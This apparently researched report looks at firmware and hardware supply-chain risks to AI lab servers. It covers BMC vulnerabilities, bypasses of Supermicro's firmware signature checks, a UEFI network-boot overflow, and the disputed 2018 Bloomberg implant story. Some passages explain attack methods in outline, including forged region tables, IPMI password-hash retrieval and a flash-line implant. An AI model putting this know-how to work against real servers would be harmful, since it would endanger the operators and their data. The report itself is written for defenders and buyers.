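Crude sabotage is much easier than theft. An attacker with BMC access can turn servers off, which takes no special skill, or restart them over and over so that no job finishes. Eclypsium says an attacker could also permanently damage hardware by raising voltages, and could spread from one BMC to others on the same management network. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize the worst cases.

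Slowing a training run would be harder to notice. Each training step is spread over many servers that wait for one another, so one slow server can delay the rest. Moore found that six makers' BMCs had commands for changing an AMD processor's power and speed limits, and that the firmware listed these commands as open to ordinary BMC users as well as administrators. According to the slides, the permissions a BMC enforces can differ from those listed in its firmware.

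Like a thief, an attacker who wanted to corrupt the model, for instance by altering its training data or code, would need control of the main operating system, which the BMC helps them get. They would also have to understand the lab's training software well enough to make a change that survives the lab's own testing, and the BMC doesn't help with that.

### One supplier's flaw in many OEMs' servers

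Servers from different manufacturers can run BMC firmware from the same supplier, such as AMI's MegaRAC. SecurityWeek reported that millions of devices use AMI's BMC products, including devices from Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Asus, Gigabyte, Huawei and Nvidia. A lab that split its order between two of these companies to reduce its risk could receive servers with much the same BMC code from both.

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that let a remote attacker bypass the login and become an administrator. It received the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw was in Redfish, a web-based interface for managing servers that is meant to replace IPMI, an older and notoriously weak protocol. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed the flaw in three devices. Eclypsium tested a physical HPE Cray XD670,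 an eight-GPU server of the kind an AI lab buys, and ran an Asus server's firmware in emulation. It examined the code of an ASRock Rack device without running it.

AMI had already patched a similar flaw in 2023. Eclypsium said that patch worked but a new flaw appeared nearby, and it couldn't tell whether the patch had been incomplete or another change had introduced the new flaw. A buyer who confirmed in 2024 that the 2023 patch was installed would still have been exposed.

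AMI released its fix in March 2025, but owners had to wait for their OEM to include it in an update. The public database of flaws run by NIST, the US standards agency, lists MegaRAC 12 versions before 12.7 and MegaRAC 13 versions before 13.5, the first fixed versions, as affected. It also lists several products from the storage company NetApp. A server's documentation may give only the OEM's version number, so the buyer may have to ask which AMI release it is based on.

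On June 25, 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies got three weeks to fix it. CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation" and gave no details about the attacks.

SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* found no public reports at the time that described attacks using the flaw. It noted that a search at the time of disclosure had found more than 1,000 possibly vulnerable systems on the internet. CISA has confirmed that someone used the flaw, but the victims, the attackers and what they did after getting in are unknown. Nothing published connects the attacks to an AI lab.

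Attackers had used other BMC flaws before this one, even though it was the first in the catalog. Moore lists exploitation of an HPE flaw from 2017, the JungleSec ransomware in 2018, and iLOBleed.

### How many BMCs have serious flaws?

HD Moore, founder of the network security company runZero, presented the largest recent count in August 2026. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that more than 86,000 BMCs were exposed to the internet and that 54% of them had at least one critical flaw. A separate scan of 126,761 BMCs on companies' internal networks found critical flaws in nearly 29%.

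The external scan began with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Searches for 79 types of device produced 170,869 addresses, and runZero's software then tried 63 network ports at each. About 126,000 addresses answered. More than a fifth of those looked like decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers, so the software recorded them without testing them. The internal figures came from networks that runZero's customers had asked it to examine.

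Moore's slides list somewhat different totals from the press reports: 82,455 BMCs on the internet and 130,430 inside companies. They list 28,532 internet hosts as critical risks, which would be about 35% of the external BMCs, compared with 54% in the press reports. The slides and the press reports may use different definitions of "critical". The share of internal BMCs listed as critical risks is close to 29% in both.

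The slides also give a measure that is more useful to a buyer, the share of devices that an attacker could easily enter without a password. Based only on flaws that were already public, the share was 2.0% on the internet and 8.3% on internal networks. With the new findings, it rose to 22.9% and 29.2%. The 22.9% figure includes the decoys in its total, and removing them would bring it to roughly 29% as well. A BMC on a private network was therefore harder to reach but no less likely to have such a flaw.

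The counts differ most for a flaw from 2013. IPMI's login process gives anyone who asks a scrambled version of an account's password, and the attacker can then test guesses against it on their own computer. TechSpot reported that as many as 75,000 of the exposed BMCs had this problem. The slides list 24,129 that returned a scrambled password, and Kerner gives a similar range. Plumb (2026) reports in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that a separate scan by researchers at Lava found more than 36,000 in July 2026. The lowest figure has the best support because it counts BMCs that returned the scrambled password when asked. The IPMI specification requires this behavior, so no patch can remove it without departing from the standard. The practical remedy is to turn IPMI off.

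None of these are random samples of AI servers. A BMC ends up on the public internet by mistake, and a lab that isolates its management network should do better. But Kerner reported that some of the exposed devices carried a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

Moore's team also showed that looking for such flaws has become cheap. They used AI models to analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, using 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in one month. They raised 620 leads, confirmed 123 flaws, and rated 23 of those as high or critical. They tested their results in emulation and on nine physical servers. Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in firmware from three makers, gave administrator access without one. An attacker with a similar budget could do the same work and keep the flaws secret.

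### OpenBMC and Nvidia's systems

An owner who wants to write or inspect BMC firmware will probably start with the open-source OpenBMC. On September 15, 2026, runZero disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. The announcement, *Lights Out* by todb (2026), describes some flaws that let an attacker bypass the login and others that let a user gain unauthorized privileges.

The August research had already explained that some BMCs failed to track which steps of IPMI's login a caller had completed. Others accepted unencrypted commands after negotiating an encrypted session. TechSpot listed OpenBMC and OpenBMC-based systems from Nvidia and H3C among those with the login problem.

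Moore's slides name one Nvidia product, BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and its own BMC. It is one of seven platforms on which Moore assessed how far an attacker could get. Nvidia's systems don't all use the same BMC firmware, so a buyer can't assume that every Nvidia server has the flaws. An AI server may have one BMC on the main board, another on a BlueField card and an HMC on the accelerator board, each with its own updates, so checking only the main BMC isn't enough. BlueField-4, in the standard Vera Rubin tray, also has a BMC chip, and a buyer should ask Nvidia whether the chip's firmware contains the September fixes.

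Those fixes are hard to track because companies modify OpenBMC for their own products. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* examines versions from IBM, Intel and Supermicro and describes how hard it is to follow one flaw through all of them. A fix in the public project reaches customers only after the company that makes their version adopts it.

Changing suppliers wouldn't avoid the wider problem, because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected BMCs from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, H3C and Fujitsu, as well as OpenBMC. But open code lets a lab look for flaws and fix them without waiting for the supplier, if it has the right engineers and is allowed to install its own firmware.

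### Accidents and tampering

Almost everything described so far is an accident or a poor design decision. The flaws are in the official firmware, so every server running an affected version has them. Moore found the same missing check in three makers' code, which looks much more like three teams making the same mistake than three acts of sabotage. Dell's newest BMC contained a backup encryption key that its developers had marked for removal before release, a label that a saboteur would be unlikely to put on a backdoor.

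Some accidental flaws look deliberate. Huawei's BMC software shipped with one default key that gave full administrator control, and changing the account's password didn't disable it. An outsider can't tell from the code alone whether anyone intended a flaw like this, and the buyer has to deal with it either way.

Supply-chain tampering changes a particular server or batch after the maker has finalized the official version, so the number of flawed BMCs on the internet doesn't show how often tampering happens. A lab can find known accidental flaws by comparing its firmware version with published advisories, but that comparison won't reveal altered firmware.

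Accidental flaws in the BMC make tampering easier. The BMC starts as soon as the server has power, so someone in a warehouse may need only a power cord and a network cable to break into it. They wouldn't have to open the case, so a seal on the lid would stay intact. They might not have to alter the firmware either, if they could add an account or change a setting that the lab never reviews.

Sometimes an attacker could log in to the BMC with its factory password, without needing a flaw. HPE, and Supermicro on newer models, give each server its own BMC password at the factory. This is safer than using one default password for every customer, but the factory has a copy, and anyone handling the server can read the password on its label. Moore collected examples of these passwords from photographs in resale listings. In the networks runZero examined, 694 HPE servers at 84 organizations were still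 using their factory passwords.

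## Does signed firmware keep malicious code off a server?

Signed firmware keeps altered code off a server if the server checks everything that will run, and many Supermicro servers didn't. Binarly, a firmware security company, kept finding ways around Supermicro's patches. After the third round, it confirmed in January 2026 that the check worked. Even a perfect check doesn't protect against flaws in the maker's own code, such as the serious one that became public in October 2026 in UEFI code that most server makers share.

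### How a server checks a signature

The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware image, signs the hash with a private key and attaches the signature to the file. The server already has the matching public key. When someone uploads the file as an update, the server recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If anyone has changed the signed contents, the check fails and the server doesn't install the file. An attacker can't make a valid signature for the changed contents without the private key.

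In the Binarly post *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) reports that the check on Supermicro's BMCs typically uses RSA-4096 signatures and SHA-512 hashes. Both are strong, and none of the attacks broke them. The attacks exploited mistakes in the code that selects which data to hash.

The hash has to cover all the code that will run. A BMC image has several regions, including a bootloader (the first code to run), a kernel (the core of the operating system) and a file system. Other regions hold settings that differ between machines, so the maker can't sign them. The server therefore needs a reliable way to identify which regions to hash.

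The private key has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can sign malicious code. SecurityWeek's *PKfail Vulnerability Allows Secure Boot Bypass on Hundreds of Computer Models* describes how the private part of a default Secure Boot key from AMI was exposed, which let attackers get around Secure Boot on hundreds of models from companies that had used the key.

Servers also have to refuse old versions. An old image with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could install it and then exploit the flaw.

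Finally, signature checks are reliable only if an attacker can't alter the code that performs them. On Supermicro's BMCs, the public key is part of the firmware already running. If someone altered that firmware before delivery, it could skip the check or use a different key. Only a root of trust that checks the BMC's firmware at startup would detect this.

### Supermicro's table

In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed and patched three flaws in its BMC update process that Nvidia's security researchers had found. Two of them, which had simple fixes, were in the code that reads an uploaded image. This code copied data without checking its size, so a malformed file could take over the BMC while the BMC was still validating it.

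The third flaw, CVE-2024-10237, was a design error. The server decided what to hash by reading a table in the uploaded image, which listed the image's regions and marked which were signed. It relied on this table before verifying that the image was genuine. An attacker could take a genuine image, put malicious code where the BMC would run it, move the original code elsewhere in the file, and add a table that pointed the check to the original code. The hash would match and the signature would pass, but the BMC would run the malicious code.

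Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that an attacker needed administrator access to the BMC or the main operating system. Rack integrators have that access while they test the machines. A dishonest technician could have used this flaw to turn a few days of access into lasting control without opening the case. Binarly confirmed the attack by running an altered image in emulation, and found that the three flaws affected hundreds of Supermicro products.

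The January 2025 patch restricted where the table's entries could point and which regions they could mark as signed, but an attacker could still supply the table. Ivanov built a new one that followed the restrictions and still directed the check away from the malicious code. Supermicro confirmed this bypass as CVE-2025-7937. Ivanov also found the original mistake in a separate version of the checking code that Supermicro used on other boards, and that flaw became CVE-2025-6198. Both vulnerabilities became public in September 2025.

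Supermicro's next patches required the table to be at a fixed location and to include an entry covering that location. This was probably meant to make the table part of the signed contents, which would have solved the problem. But an attacker could write an entry that satisfied the rule while keeping their changes to the table out of the hash. One patch also removed the restrictions added in January. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly bypassed both patches, and Supermicro assigned the new bypasses CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007.

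Supermicro released the final patches in January 2026. On boards with the first version of the checking code, the server now checks that the table it reads is the one it includes in the hash. If an attacker changes the table, the hash changes and the signature check fails. On boards with the other version, the new rules prevent an attacker from redirecting the check away from the bootloader, kernel or file system. Ivanov reviewed one board of each kind and concluded that the patches block these attacks.

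Binarly sells tools that detect such flaws, so it benefits from the publicity, but Supermicro confirmed the bypasses and Binarly published working examples of all four. Those examples also make unpatched servers much easier to attack. A buyer who installed every update promptly would still have had a flawed check for the whole of 2025, so a supplier's assurance that a server was "fully patched" was not useful that year.

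### Why the root of trust didn't stop it

Ivanov demonstrated CVE-2025-6198 on the X13SEM-F, a motherboard documented as having a root of trust for its BMC firmware. The root of trust's startup check should have caught altered firmware even if it got into the flash.

The startup check covered only the bootloader, which then started the kernel without checking it. Ivanov left the bootloader unchanged and altered the kernel. The board accepted the update, and a connection to its debugging pins confirmed that the altered kernel ran. The root of trust relied on the update check to keep a bad kernel out of the flash, so the flaw in the update check defeated the root of trust as well.

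The same board accepted older firmware versions. It also used test keys to check parts of the image at startup, a problem Binarly had reported earlier. Supermicro had replied that additional code checked the image with its production keys. That reply looked weaker after Ivanov showed that a check with production keys could also fail.

Binarly found the opposite combination on another board, the X12STL-F. Its update check used a fixed list of regions, so an attacker couldn't substitute a table. But the root of trust was turned off, even though the board's BMC chip supports one. Binarly installed untrusted firmware with a programmer, a device that writes directly to a flash chip, and the BMC ran it. Someone who opened the case at a factory or warehouse could bypass the update check the same way.

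"Supports a root of trust" may describe only the chip. A buyer therefore has to ask whether Supermicro has switched the feature on for the exact model's board, and whether the startup check continues past the bootloader to the kernel and file system.

### What the final patches left open

Ivanov's first concern about the January 2026 firmware is that Supermicro still signs with the same private key, so the flawed older versions still have valid signatures. The new firmware rejects them only because its rules don't allow their internal layout. Changing the key would be a more dependable barrier. Supermicro could sign one release with the old key and include a new public key in it. A server running that release would then reject everything signed before the change.

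The other concern is where the new check runs. On the X13SEM-F, the earlier checking code ran in OP-TEE, a small protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system. Supermicro put the January 2026 fix in the main operating system instead, and Ivanov found no clear reason for this. An attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the new rules. The patch should stop someone who has only an administrator's login and a doctored file, but it is weaker against someone who has already broken into the BMC through another flaw, and there have been many such flaws.

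Supermicro has said it knows of no exploitation of these flaws. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful attack would be hard for Supermicro to detect because the altered image would pass the server's own check.

Binarly advises owners to download firmware only from the maker's website and to compare the file's hash with the one published there. This catches a file that someone swapped or altered on the way to the lab, but it doesn't stop attackers who upload their own file, since they won't check its hash.

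### A flaw in genuine firmware

The October 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-97631, was in EDK II, the open-source code that most makers use to build their UEFI firmware. The makers had signed the flawed code themselves, so an attacker could exploit it without forging an update.

The faulty code handles network booting, which loads a server's operating system over the network. Data centers use this to install and recover servers, and many servers try it first whenever they power on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). An attacker who can reach the server during the short time it is booting this way can, without a password, send it oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that the attacker can always crash the startup, but has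 to know the target's exact firmware build to run code. That is a modest obstacle when the target runs an OEM's standard release, because the attacker can study the same release.

In a demonstration by Google's researchers, the attack code repaired the damaged memory so that the machine wouldn't crash, then disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. The attack code runs only once, but it can install other code that runs at every startup, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026).

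A new server may be especially exposed because the lab will often install its operating system by network boot, using whatever UEFI version the factory loaded weeks or months earlier. Updating UEFI first or installing over an isolated network would be safer.

The mistake dates from April 2008. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, had already warned of nine others in the same package in its notice *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024). The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, yet servers kept starting with correctly signed copies of it. In February 2026 TianoCore, the project that runs EDK II, ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages.

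### From the shared code to the server

A fix for EDK II first goes into the shared code, and UEFI suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix then add it to their versions. The OEM builds, tests and signs an update for each server model, and the buyer installs it.

The Hacker News, Slashdot and ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) give these dates for the October flaw:

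| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Google's firmware team finds the flaw with AI tools |
| Early September | An Anthropic research model finds it independently |
| September | AMI posts a description and a fix in public |
| October 15 | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
| October 22 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| October 26 | Microsoft fixes Project Mu, its own version of EDK II |
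| November 11–13 | HPE builds corrected firmware for several server families |

About five months passed between Google's discovery and the fix in the shared code. Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw confidential until a coordinated announcement in January 2027, by which time more OEMs might have had updates ready. AMI's public post ended that plan. Attackers could then study the fix to learn about the flaw while most servers still had it.

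HPE needed about four more weeks after October 15. Supermicro has been releasing fixes model by model. For many older boards it provides them only on request, so a lab with those boards has to know about the flaw and ask. AMD referred customers to the companies that made their hardware.

An earlier case suggests HPE was fairly quick. CERT/CC notified Insyde on April 8, 2026 of another set of UEFI flaws, one of which allowed a full Secure Boot bypass. One manufacturer said it was adding AMI's patch to its firmware and would release an update before July 14. If that manufacturer was notified at about the same time as Insyde, it needed around three months to release the update.

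The buyer's own step, testing and installing the update, can be the slowest. An OEM's update often combines a few security fixes with many other changes, which Eclypsium notes can alter settings or cause compatibility problems, so the owner has to test everything again. Installing a UEFI update also means restarting the server, which a lab in the middle of a training run will want to put off. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the October fix could take months to reach deployed machines. ThreatRoundup reports that Anthropic estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes in general.

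While waiting for the update, an OEM's customer could turn off network booting on servers that start from their own disks, and isolate the network it uses for installations. Linux distributions package a version of EDK II for virtual machines. Updating that package doesn't change the physical server's firmware, though the customer could mistake it for the fix.

By December 2, ThreatRoundup had found no reports of attackers using the flaw, though exploit code was reportedly available in three public repositories.

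### What a valid signature proves

If the check works, a valid signature proves that someone with the maker's private key signed this code and that nobody has changed it since. This is good evidence of where the code came from, because a warehouse worker or rack integrator without the key can't pass off an altered image as the maker's. The proof applies only to the regions that the server hashed, which don't include stored settings or user accounts.

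A signature doesn't show whether code is safe, and it remains valid after someone finds a flaw unless the maker or owner revokes it. In a June 2026 notice, CERT/CC described signed UEFI programs that attackers could use to run their own code before the operating system starts. Any machine that trusted the vendor's certificate would accept these programs. The remedy was to add them to a list of forbidden signatures stored on each machine, so machines without the updated list were still exposed. A buyer should check both that list and the firmware version on delivered servers.

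The signature doesn't protect against a compromised maker either. The maker signs the firmware after its engineers have written the code and combined it with code from suppliers. If an intruder or a dishonest employee changes the code before then, the maker will sign the altered version, and every server will accept it as genuine. The same is true of the firmware on accelerators.

When firmware contains malicious code, it can be hard to tell afterwards how it got there. The security firm VulnCheck reported that firmware for ZBTLink routers appeared to have shipped with a backdoor based on an old public project. On Eclypsium's podcast, the hosts debated whether this was a supply-chain attack, negligence or a deliberate choice by the manufacturer. A valid signature wouldn't have settled the question, because it would have been valid in all three cases.

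## Was Bloomberg's 2018 report of implanted chips true?

The report was probably not true in the form Bloomberg published. On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. As far as is publicly known, nobody has since produced one of the chips or a photograph of one, but engineers have shown that such a chip could work. There is better evidence for a simpler problem, in which customers downloaded malicious code from a supplier's update site.

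### What Bloomberg reported

The reporters, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, described tampering at the factory. According to Brown and Zhao's summary in *SinoTech* (2018), agents of China's People's Liberation Army bribed or threatened Chinese manufacturers that worked for Supermicro's suppliers. The technology writer John Gruber mentions threats of inspections that would close the plants. Embedded Artistry's *Musings on Supply Chain Vulnerability in Light of “The Big Hack”* (2018), an engineer's commentary, gives the period as 2014 to 2015.

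The security researcher Trammell Hudson quotes many of Bloomberg's details in *Modchips of the State*, the transcript of a conference talk. Bloomberg described a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that looked like a signal conditioning coupler, a minor part found on many boards. The chip reportedly connected to the BMC, through which it could alter the server's operating system to accept further changes and contact the attackers' computers for more code. In one case, the chips were reportedly thin enough to fit between the layers of the circuit board.

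Bloomberg's account of Amazon began with Elemental, a video technology company that Amazon acquired in 2015 and whose servers came from Supermicro. Bloomberg reported that testers found the chip on Elemental's boards and that Amazon told the US authorities. Amazon then supposedly checked its whole network and found more of the chips in a Beijing data center. The Defense Department and the CIA also bought Elemental servers, but Brown and Zhao note that Bloomberg didn't suggest those machines contained implanted chips.

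Apple had planned to order more than 30,000 Supermicro servers over two years. According to Bloomberg, Apple found malicious chips in the summer of 2015, reported them to the FBI and dropped Supermicro the following year, for what it called unrelated reasons. One official said the attack eventually affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors.

Bloomberg said 17 unnamed people had confirmed the story, including six current and former national security officials, two people inside AWS and three senior insiders at Apple. One of the officials and the two AWS insiders described the attack on Elemental and Amazon in detail. Four of the six officials confirmed that Apple was a victim.

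However, Bloomberg wrote that 17 people confirmed the manipulation of the hardware "and other elements of the attacks", which doesn't mean that all 17 had seen a chip or even knew about one. Some of the most striking details had very few sources. The figure of almost 30 companies came from one official, the PLA's role in inserting the chips from two, and the claim about chips between the layers from one person who had seen pictures.

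On October 9 Bloomberg reported in a second story that an unnamed US telecom company had found tampered Supermicro hardware that August. The security writer Schneier (2018) pointed out in *Another Bloomberg Story about Supply-Chain Hardware Attacks from China* that this implant was different from the one in the first story. The second story therefore couldn't confirm the first one's account of the chip, although it suggested a wider problem with Supermicro equipment.

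### The denials

These companies responded with details that someone could have disproved, whereas companies often answer reports of a hack with a vague sentence about taking security seriously.

Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It also disputed smaller points, saying that its Siri assistant had never run on servers bought from Supermicro and that data from Topsy, another service it owned, was on about 2,000 Supermicro servers rather than 7,000. Robertson had said on television that Apple found the chips through a random spot check of some problematic servers, a claim Apple called completely untrue.

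On October 8 Apple's vice president for information security, George Stathakopoulos, repeated the denial in a letter to the leaders of the Senate and House commerce committees. Knowingly misleading Congress can be a crime, so this letter should carry more weight than a press statement. Stathakopoulos wrote that Apple had been investigating since Bloomberg first contacted it in October 2017, and that the reporters had offered only vague secondhand accounts of the chips. He added that Apple's own tools continuously scan for the kind of outbound traffic the altered servers supposedly sent, and had found nothing.

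Amazon's denial also came from a senior security official, AWS chief information security officer Steve Schmidt. In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, he wrote that Amazon had commissioned one outside security report on Elemental before buying it, that the report found no problem with chips or modified hardware, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. He said Amazon had found no malicious chips in Beijing or anywhere else and hadn't taken part in a government investigation. Bloomberg had also linked the chips to Amazon's sale of equipment in China to a partner called Sinnet. Schmidt replied that Sinnet had owned and run the data centers from the start, and that new Chinese rules required the sale.

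Supermicro (2018) told customers on October 18 that nobody had shown it an altered board and no government agency had warned it of one.

Gruber concluded that either Bloomberg was badly wrong about Apple and Amazon, or both companies had issued blatantly false denials. He thought Apple's publicists would say nothing rather than lie, and he gave particular weight to Schmidt's signature because Schmidt would have known about such a breach. A secrecy order could explain why the companies might say nothing, but it seems much less likely to explain detailed falsehoods, including one sent to Congress.

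By October 24, Apple, Amazon and Supermicro had called for a retraction, according to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018). Bloomberg stood by the story and said that its reporters and editors had vetted it thoroughly.

### What the agencies knew

The first official statements supported the companies but revealed little about the chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on October 5 that it had "no reason to doubt" the assessments by Apple and AWS. The US Department of Homeland Security used nearly the same words the next day, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported. Neither agency described any findings of its own, and both responded within two days of Bloomberg's report, which left very little time for a new investigation. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* noted that the statements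 didn't rule out spy chips on Supermicro's boards.

Later remarks by US officials went somewhat further. On October 10 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, refused to confirm or deny an investigation but warned senators to be careful what they read. The same day Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said he could find nothing that tied the article's claims to real events. AppleInsider quotes him asking anyone who could "hand us a board" to come forward. On October 18 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said US intelligence had seen no evidence of the attack, but added, "we're not taking anything for granted" (interview in CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018)).

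Joyce's appeal is the most useful of these statements because it gave anyone with evidence an obvious place to take it. Business Insider (2018) reported that by December Joyce still hadn't seen any, and that no other reporters had independently confirmed the story.

Joyce and Coats may not have known about a tightly held investigation, or they may have been protecting one. But they volunteered more than they needed to, whereas Wray refused to comment, which is the usual way to protect a secret.

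### What Supermicro's audit covered

On December 11, 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had found no malicious hardware on its boards. The firm had tested what Supermicro called a representative sample, which included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer boards.

Fortune (2018) pointed out that Supermicro published neither the report nor the firm's name. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co. and that customers could ask for more detail. Menn (2018) also reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that Nardello had examined software and design files and had found no unauthorized parts or unexpected signals leaving the boards.

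The audit is reasonable evidence against chips in Supermicro's standard design or in a large share of its boards, but much weaker evidence against a few altered boards sent to chosen customers. Supermicro's announcement didn't give the number of boards tested. If one board in a thousand had a chip, a random sample of 100 would include no altered boards about nine times in ten. Menn's source described the older boards as versions sold to Apple and Amazon, which may mean boards of the same model rather than ones removed from those companies' servers. Supermicro also chose and paid the firm, though it is unclear who else would have.

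### Could a chip that small control a server?

An implant like the one Bloomberg described could work in principle. When a server gets power, the BMC reads its firmware from a flash chip on the board, one bit at a time along a wire. On the design that Hudson studied, this wire passes through a resistor of about 1.2 square millimeters. An attacker could replace the resistor with a chip that looks the same and changes some of the bits on their way to the BMC. The flash would still hold the correct firmware, so comparing a copy of its contents with the maker's file would not reveal the change.

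Hudson built a device to test this idea. The chip would replace a resistor on a single wire, so it would have no power supply and no access to the clock signal that times the data or to the BMC's requests, which travel on other wires. Hudson's solution was to draw power from the data signal, work out the timing from the pattern of bits and identify the BMC's place in the firmware from the data passing by.

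The device can also only interrupt the signal, so it can change a 1 to a 0 but not the reverse. Most of the firmware is compressed code, which mixes ones and zeros throughout, so the device can't write arbitrary data there. But unused flash memory is all ones, so the device can write anything there by changing some of them to zeros.

The part of the flash that stores the BMC's settings has plenty of unused space. As the BMC reads this part, Hudson's device inserts a new version of a network settings file. The BMC runs that file as a script during startup, including any commands the attacker put in it. Makers can't sign these settings, so a signature check wouldn't catch the change.

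Hudson's script only printed a message to prove that it had run. With an emulated BMC, the attack succeeded about half the time. On real hardware it worked about once in 80 attempts, though Hudson had initially estimated perhaps one in eight. The device was also larger than the resistor it was meant to replace. Hudson argued that better engineering would solve both problems, since a small processor fits easily into 1.2 square millimeters. That is believable for a government with its own chip designers, but Hudson didn't build the smaller, more reliable version.

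In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Cambridge hardware security researcher Theodore Markettos identified the board in Bloomberg's animation as Supermicro's B1DRi. The animation showed the supposed implant in an empty space meant for an alternative flash chip, beside the wires between the flash and the BMC. Hudson also thought this was the right place for it. The pictured part had six connections, enough for four signal wires and two for power, so it wouldn't have had most of the limitations of Hudson's device.

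Markettos suggested that a chip there could change a few startup instructions so that the BMC fetched its operating system over the network from a computer the attacker controlled. The chip then wouldn't have to contain a complete set of malicious firmware. The attack would work only if the BMC's startup code allowed network loading, which Markettos called "a substantial if".

A hardware engineer replied that a part placed in the empty space wouldn't touch the necessary wires, and that two chips sending data on one wire would interfere with each other. Markettos agreed that the attacker would have to change the board's layout files. The second problem was easier to solve, because an implant with a stronger output could overpower the genuine flash chip. The pictures may not have deserved this much attention, since Hudson described the one showing the chip on the board as an artist's conception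 rather than a photograph.

### Would anyone do it this way?

Supermicro argued in its October letter that its designs were too complex and too secret for an outsider to add a working chip. Hudson disagreed, because an attacker doesn't need the whole design. The flash chip is a standard part, and its public data sheet describes how to communicate with it.

Supermicro had a better argument about its inspections. Hudson visited a circuit-board factory in Guangzhou to see what an attacker would have to get past. To add wiring, an attacker would have to change the files that control drilling or etching. An automatic camera compares the bare board with its design, and an electrical test then checks the connections. Bloomberg's claim that chips were placed between the board's layers is the hardest to believe. Factories don't normally install parts at that stage, so anyone who found one there would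 know it was deliberate.

An attacker would also find it difficult to limit the attack to chosen victims, since altered boards of a standard model could go to customers who might take one apart. A very large order might let the attacker identify the buyer, but Hudson thought it would be easier to intercept a finished server in transit, as the US government is known to have done with network equipment.

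An attacker could also control a BMC in easier ways than altering bits on a wire. On another large maker's server, Hudson found connection points that gave full control of the BMC without a password, so a chip attached there would need none of the difficult timing. Someone at the factory could also load malicious firmware into the flash. The customer's first update could erase that firmware, whereas an added chip would remain. This advantage is limited, though, because malicious firmware can also survive updates. The iLOBleed malware stayed on HPE servers by faking theirs.

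Finally, the attacker would have to communicate with the server. Markettos thought that blocking the BMC's outbound traffic might stop a simple implant. Hudson noted that a more advanced one could put code into the main operating system and hide its messages in ordinary traffic. Apple's clean scans therefore don't rule out every implant, but they count against the one Bloomberg described, which contacted outside computers.

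### Weighing the sources against the missing chip

The best reason to believe Bloomberg is the number and variety of its sources. Government officials and employees of two companies would have had little reason to invent the same story. Secrecy could also explain why no photographs of the boards have become public. If the FBI had seized the boards for a counterintelligence case, the photographs would be classified, and anyone who leaked them would risk prison.

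But the sources may not have been independent. If one agency had warned several companies about a possible attack on Supermicro boards, dozens of people would have heard of it, and some would have repeated it as an attack that had happened. A reporter who called them later would have found that their accounts agreed, even if nobody had lied. This is speculation, but it would explain why so many people supported the story while Apple's engineers couldn't find any such attack. One security engineer who worked on Apple's internal investigation told BuzzFeed News that the investigators had received no hardware, chips or emails to examine, according to Gizmodo.

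Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert named in Bloomberg's article, held a similar view. He cast doubt on the finished story in a podcast interview on October 9. He wrote on the site Securing Hardware that he was confident both that there was "some truth to the story" and that details had been lost in translation. He added that even skilled software security experts get hardware details wrong, and that these details had passed through several people.

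The strongest evidence against Bloomberg's report is that no implanted chip has surfaced. By November 2018, Schneier had decided that the story was plausible but not real. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, he reasoned that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared by then.

That argument has become stronger with time. Data centers usually replace servers after several years, so many boards from 2014 and 2015 must have gone to resellers and recyclers. A researcher could buy one for a modest price and would become famous for finding a chip on it. After the article appeared, many groups took their Supermicro machines apart. River Loop Security, a firm hired to examine one board, found a part on a test pad that didn't seem to belong there. An X-ray showed that the part was an inductor, an ordinary component that can't run code.

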